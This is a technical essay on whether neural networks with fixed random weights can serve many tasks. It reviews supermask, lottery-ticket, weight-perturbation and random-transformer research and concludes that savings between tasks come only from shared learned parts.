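A chip with random weights built in is only worth making if the same weights work for many tasks. Tasks can share a network in two ways. In reuse, every task runs on the same random weights but gets its own mask, adapter or token table, fitted from scratch. In transfer, learning one task lets the next be learned with fewer examples or fewer trained numbers than it would need alone. People expect transfer from a general-purpose model, but most of the evidence for random networks concerns reuse.

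### One network, a hundred masks

An ordinary network trained on one task and then another usually gets much worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that avoids this by keeping the weights of one random network fixed and storing a separate mask for each task.

In their largest image test, they divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into 100 tasks of ten categories each. They used edge-popup to find a mask for each task in the same random ResNet-50, whose weights were signed constants. The system was given the task each picture came from, so it only had to choose among ten categories.

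| Method | Average accuracy | Storage for all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate trained network per task | 92.6% | 10,223 MB |
| One random network, largest masks | 89.6% | 195 MB |
| One random network, medium masks | 88.7% | 101 MB |
| One random network, smallest masks | 86.4% | 66 MB |
| BatchE | 81.5% | 125 MB |

BatchE trains a network on the first task and then learns a small set of scaling factors for each later one. The random network with the largest masks did much better than BatchE and came within three points of the separate networks, using about a fiftieth of their storage. It still made 40% more errors than the separate networks. Some of this gap may be due to transfer, because the inner layers of each separate network had also trained on the earlier tasks.

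A single ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 categories at once takes up 102 MB, and would probably beat every method in the table if its predictions were restricted to the ten possible categories. But it needs all the data at the same time, whereas the masks can be added one by one.

The same paper contains one clear case of transfer between tasks. On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories, here divided into 20 tasks), accuracy improved when each new mask started from the average of the earlier masks instead of from random scores. The random weights were the same either way, so the improvement must have come from the earlier masks.

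### Working out which mask to use

Inputs often come without a label for the task they belong to. One solution is to try every mask and pick the one that gives the most confident answer, but with 2,500 tasks that takes 2,500 passes through the network. Wortsman and colleagues found a way to choose the mask in a single pass.

The method blends all k masks, giving each a share α of 1/k, and runs the input through the blended network. It then calculates the entropy of the output, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes and low when one class dominates. Finally, it calculates the slope of the entropy with respect to each share and picks the mask with the most negative slope, because a small increase in that mask's share would reduce the entropy most.

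Suppose a one-layer network has two classes and two masks. For some input, the first mask alone would put one class ahead by a score of 2, and the second alone would put it ahead by 0.2. An equal blend of the masks gives a lead of 1.1, or probabilities of 75% and 25%. The slope of the entropy is −0.41 with respect to the first mask's share and −0.04 with respect to the second's, so the method chooses the first mask.

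When tasks are hard to tell apart, a slower version discards the less promising half of the masks, recalculates the slopes and repeats. This takes about 12 rounds for 2,500 masks. Giving the network many more outputs than classes also helps. During training, each mask learns to lower the spare outputs for its own task, so low spare outputs are another sign of the right mask.

Wortsman and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. Their method learned 2,500 such tasks one after another and identified the task from a single image, which amounts to choosing among 25,000 classes. After 250 tasks, accuracy was 94.9%. Two well-known methods that protect important weights from change had scored 34% and 29% after ten tasks, though they don't store a new mask for every task.

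The method even worked without task labels during training. Every 100 batches, it started a new mask if the existing ones all looked about equally suitable.

The number of tasks is impressive, but the tasks are nearly identical. A fully connected network doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbors, so scrambled digits are exactly as hard for it as ordinary ones. The scrambling also makes the right mask easy to identify, because under any other mask the input looks like noise and the network's output is uncertain. In another test, where the tasks were digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, the researchers used the slower version and gave it 128 images at once.

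*Supermasks in Superposition* shows that one random network can serve a hundred groups of photographs when someone specifies the group, and thousands of scrambled digit tasks without that information. It also reports that inferring the task is less reliable on harder and more varied problems, where a mask can be confident about inputs from the wrong task. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) describes a later version that trains each mask together with a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so nobody has to specify the task.

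Storage grows with every task too. The network for the 2,500 digit tasks has about 315,000 weights, so a mask with one bit per weight takes 39 kilobytes and all 2,500 masks take almost 100 megabytes. Storing the random network requires only its seed. Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing the masks in a second network of fixed size, which recovers a stored pattern from a rough starting guess. They demonstrated this on only five tasks with two digits each.

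### Switching tasks with a seed

Hazan and colleagues instead kept the trained part the same and changed the random part. They trained one rank-4 adapter on MNIST with three random networks, generated from the seeds 42, 43 and 44. The adapter learned to recognize the digits 1 to 3 with the first network, 4 to 6 with the second, and 7 to 9 with the third. Training cycled through all three networks in every epoch.

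Afterwards, each seed gave 97% to 99% accuracy on its own digits, but the network mistook other digits for one of that seed's three. In a second experiment, where the network could also answer "none of these", it recognized 93% to 99% of each seed's digits and rejected 95% to 99% of the others.

A single set of trained parameters can therefore perform three tasks, depending on which random weights surround it. This shows that the random weights affect the output even on MNIST, where removing them hardly changes the accuracy. But the seed only selects among three behaviors that the adapter learned from labeled digits. A task number supplied as an extra input would presumably work just as well. The experiment also doesn't show that a new seed would give the adapter a new skill, because the adapter was trained on all three groups.

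### Do lottery tickets carry over to new data?

Tasks might also share a lottery ticket. If a ticket found on one set of images also trains well on another, the search for it, which takes a lot of computation, has to be done only once. In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) tested this with VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on six image collections, ranging from Fashion-MNIST to ImageNet and Places365 (photographs of scenes). They found a ticket on one collection, gave it a new random readout and trained it on another.

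Tickets from the two largest collections, ImageNet and Places365, did well everywhere, often nearly as well as tickets found on the target data. Tickets from small collections transferred less well. The number of categories mattered too. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but tickets from CIFAR-100 transferred better, even to simple images of clothing and house numbers.

This is decent evidence that a good mask for photographs isn't specific to one collection. It is weaker evidence about random weights, because Morcos and colleagues reset the surviving weights to values from early in training, when they had already learned something from the source images, and then trained all of them on the new task. Their control network had both a shuffled mask and redrawn weights, so the comparison can't separate the value of the mask from that of the starting weights. *Universality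 of Winning Tickets* (2021) adds that swapping tickets between tasks doesn't readily show which parts of the tickets the tasks share.

Theorists define "universal" more precisely. A ticket is universal for a family of functions if a readout on its outputs can approximate every function in the family to a chosen accuracy. For example, a ticket with the outputs x, x² and x³ is universal for cubic functions of one input, because every cubic is a weighted sum of these plus a constant. Theorists have proved that large enough random networks contain tickets that are universal for certain families without any change to the surviving weights.

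Each new task then requires only a new readout, which is the random-features method with a well-chosen set of features. But choosing the mask requires knowing the family of functions in advance, and the resulting ticket covers only that family. The ticket can also be huge if the functions have many inputs.

### Random changes to pretrained weights

Pretrained networks are much easier to adapt to new tasks, perhaps so easy that guessing is enough. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add a small random number to every weight of a pretrained language model, then check whether the altered model does better on a task. They measure how often it does with the solution density,

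δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the vector of pretrained weights, ε is the random change to them, and s is the task score. δ(m) is the probability that a random change raises the score by at least m. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this probability rose steadily with size.

The altered models were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 of them on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. A model that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another, and the rankings for different tasks agreed less in larger models.

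To make use of this, they draw up to 5,000 random changes, score each altered model on a small set of examples, keep the best 50 and answer each question by a vote among them. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although the models trained with reinforcement learning answered each question only once. Part of the gain was superficial, since on grade-school math problems a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19 points from putting its answers in the required format and 12 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

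The method failed without pretraining. Networks with random weights still scored near zero at every size on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This was almost inevitable, because a tiny change to a model that can't write a sentence won't enable it to solve arithmetic puzzles.

In a smaller but more informative experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves such as waves, lines and steps, then made 1,000 copies with randomly altered weights and had each continue a straight line. After training on many kinds of curve, the copies continued the line in many different ways, some of which fitted it well. After training on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect. With no training, altering the weights barely affected the shape of the output, and no copy came close to the line.

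This doesn't contradict the theorems about strong lottery tickets, because a good mask changes the weights greatly. In a layer with a thousand inputs per unit, the random weights have a standard deviation of about 0.045. Removing half of them makes a root-mean-square change of about 0.032, roughly 30 times the 0.001 that Gan and Isola used to measure density.

### Are the experts really in the weights?

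In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. They left every weight alone and changed only the language model's output scores, one for each token it might write next. Each variant has its own list of random numbers and adds that same list to the scores at every token of every answer. If "so" scores 2.0 and "then" scores 1.9, a variant that adds 0.3 to "then" and nothing to "so" will write "then" instead. As before, the variants that do best on a small set of examples vote on the answer.

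The table shows accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, with 50 votes per question. Dufour and colleagues tried 5,000 random weight changes but only 1,000 random score shifts. The last column shows the accuracy of the most common answer when the original model, without weight changes or score shifts, answers with some randomness.

| Task | Original model | Weight changes | Score shifts | Repeated answers |
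|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Grade-school math | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Programming | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| Stories | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| Chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

Across four model sizes, score shifts were more accurate than weight changes in 13 of 15 comparisons on reasoning tasks and within 0.6 points in the other two. They were usually worse on programming, stories and chemistry. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When each method had 5,000 tries under the original procedure, the two were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases, and each did better in three of the other six.

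Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from producing varied answers, filtering out bad variants and voting. On a strong model, varied answers and voting are nearly enough by themselves, as the last column shows. Filtering matters more for weak models. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at most 34.3% with repeated answers, compared with 37.4% with filtered weight changes.

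Changing weights resembles shifting scores because a small weight change alters the output almost linearly, as in the neural tangent kernel. On Countdown, this linear approximation correctly predicted about 90% of the cases where a weight change altered the model's preferred next token. The location of the change in the network matters little. Altering a single component of the first layer produced at least 85% of the gain.

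This is a convincing reason not to treat the gains as proof of nearby experts, but such experts may still exist. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, while the solution density was still rising at 32 billion. Tests of individual altered models, without voting, have had mixed results. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes at several sizes and kept the best 20. On new math problems, at least one of the 20 still beat the original for 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of them did. Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, compared two ways of searching for good changes to a 7-billion-parameter model, and which did better depended on the set of Countdown puzzles.

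This disagreement matters little for random networks, because both methods start from a model that can already solve some of the problems. Shifting the output scores of an untrained model would still produce meaningless output.

### Where the generality comes from

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that a wide enough transformer with random weights can, with probability one, exactly imitate every transformer of a given smaller size. Only the input embedding has to change. The theorem covers transformers with attention but no feed-forward blocks. It comes closest to showing that the generality lies in the random network, and it helps to explain why random transformers with trained token tables can do so many algorithmic tasks.

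They compare the random transformer to a universal Turing machine, a fixed machine that can run any program. The embedding serves as the program, so the network is general-purpose but can't do anything useful until someone supplies the embedding.

The program is also long. A target with two layers, two heads per layer, 16 numbers per token and 8 per head has 2,048 weights. For this target, the theorem requires a random transformer of width 160, whose embedding has 16 × 160 = 2,560 numbers, more than the target has weights. The required width grows exponentially with depth, reaching about 8 × 10¹⁵ for a target with the shape of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Liu and colleagues prove that at this depth, any construction that copies the target's attention patterns needs a width of more than 12⁶, or about 3 million.

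The random network helps with each task by mixing the input in many ways, which a mask or embedding can use instead of building everything from scratch. But the weights were drawn before anyone chose a task, so they contain no information about digits, photographs or language. Everything specific to a task has to come from the part fitted to it. If each task has its own mask, the hundredth mask takes about as much storage as the first.

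In the experiments above, savings from one task to the next appeared only where the tasks shared something learned, such as an average of earlier masks, a ticket found on a large image collection, or pretrained weights. The frozen GPT-2 and Gemma layers discussed earlier beat random ones for the same reason. A random network could get this benefit if its tasks shared a trained part, such as one adapter or token table, but that part would have to be large enough to hold both what the tasks have in common and what distinguishes them.
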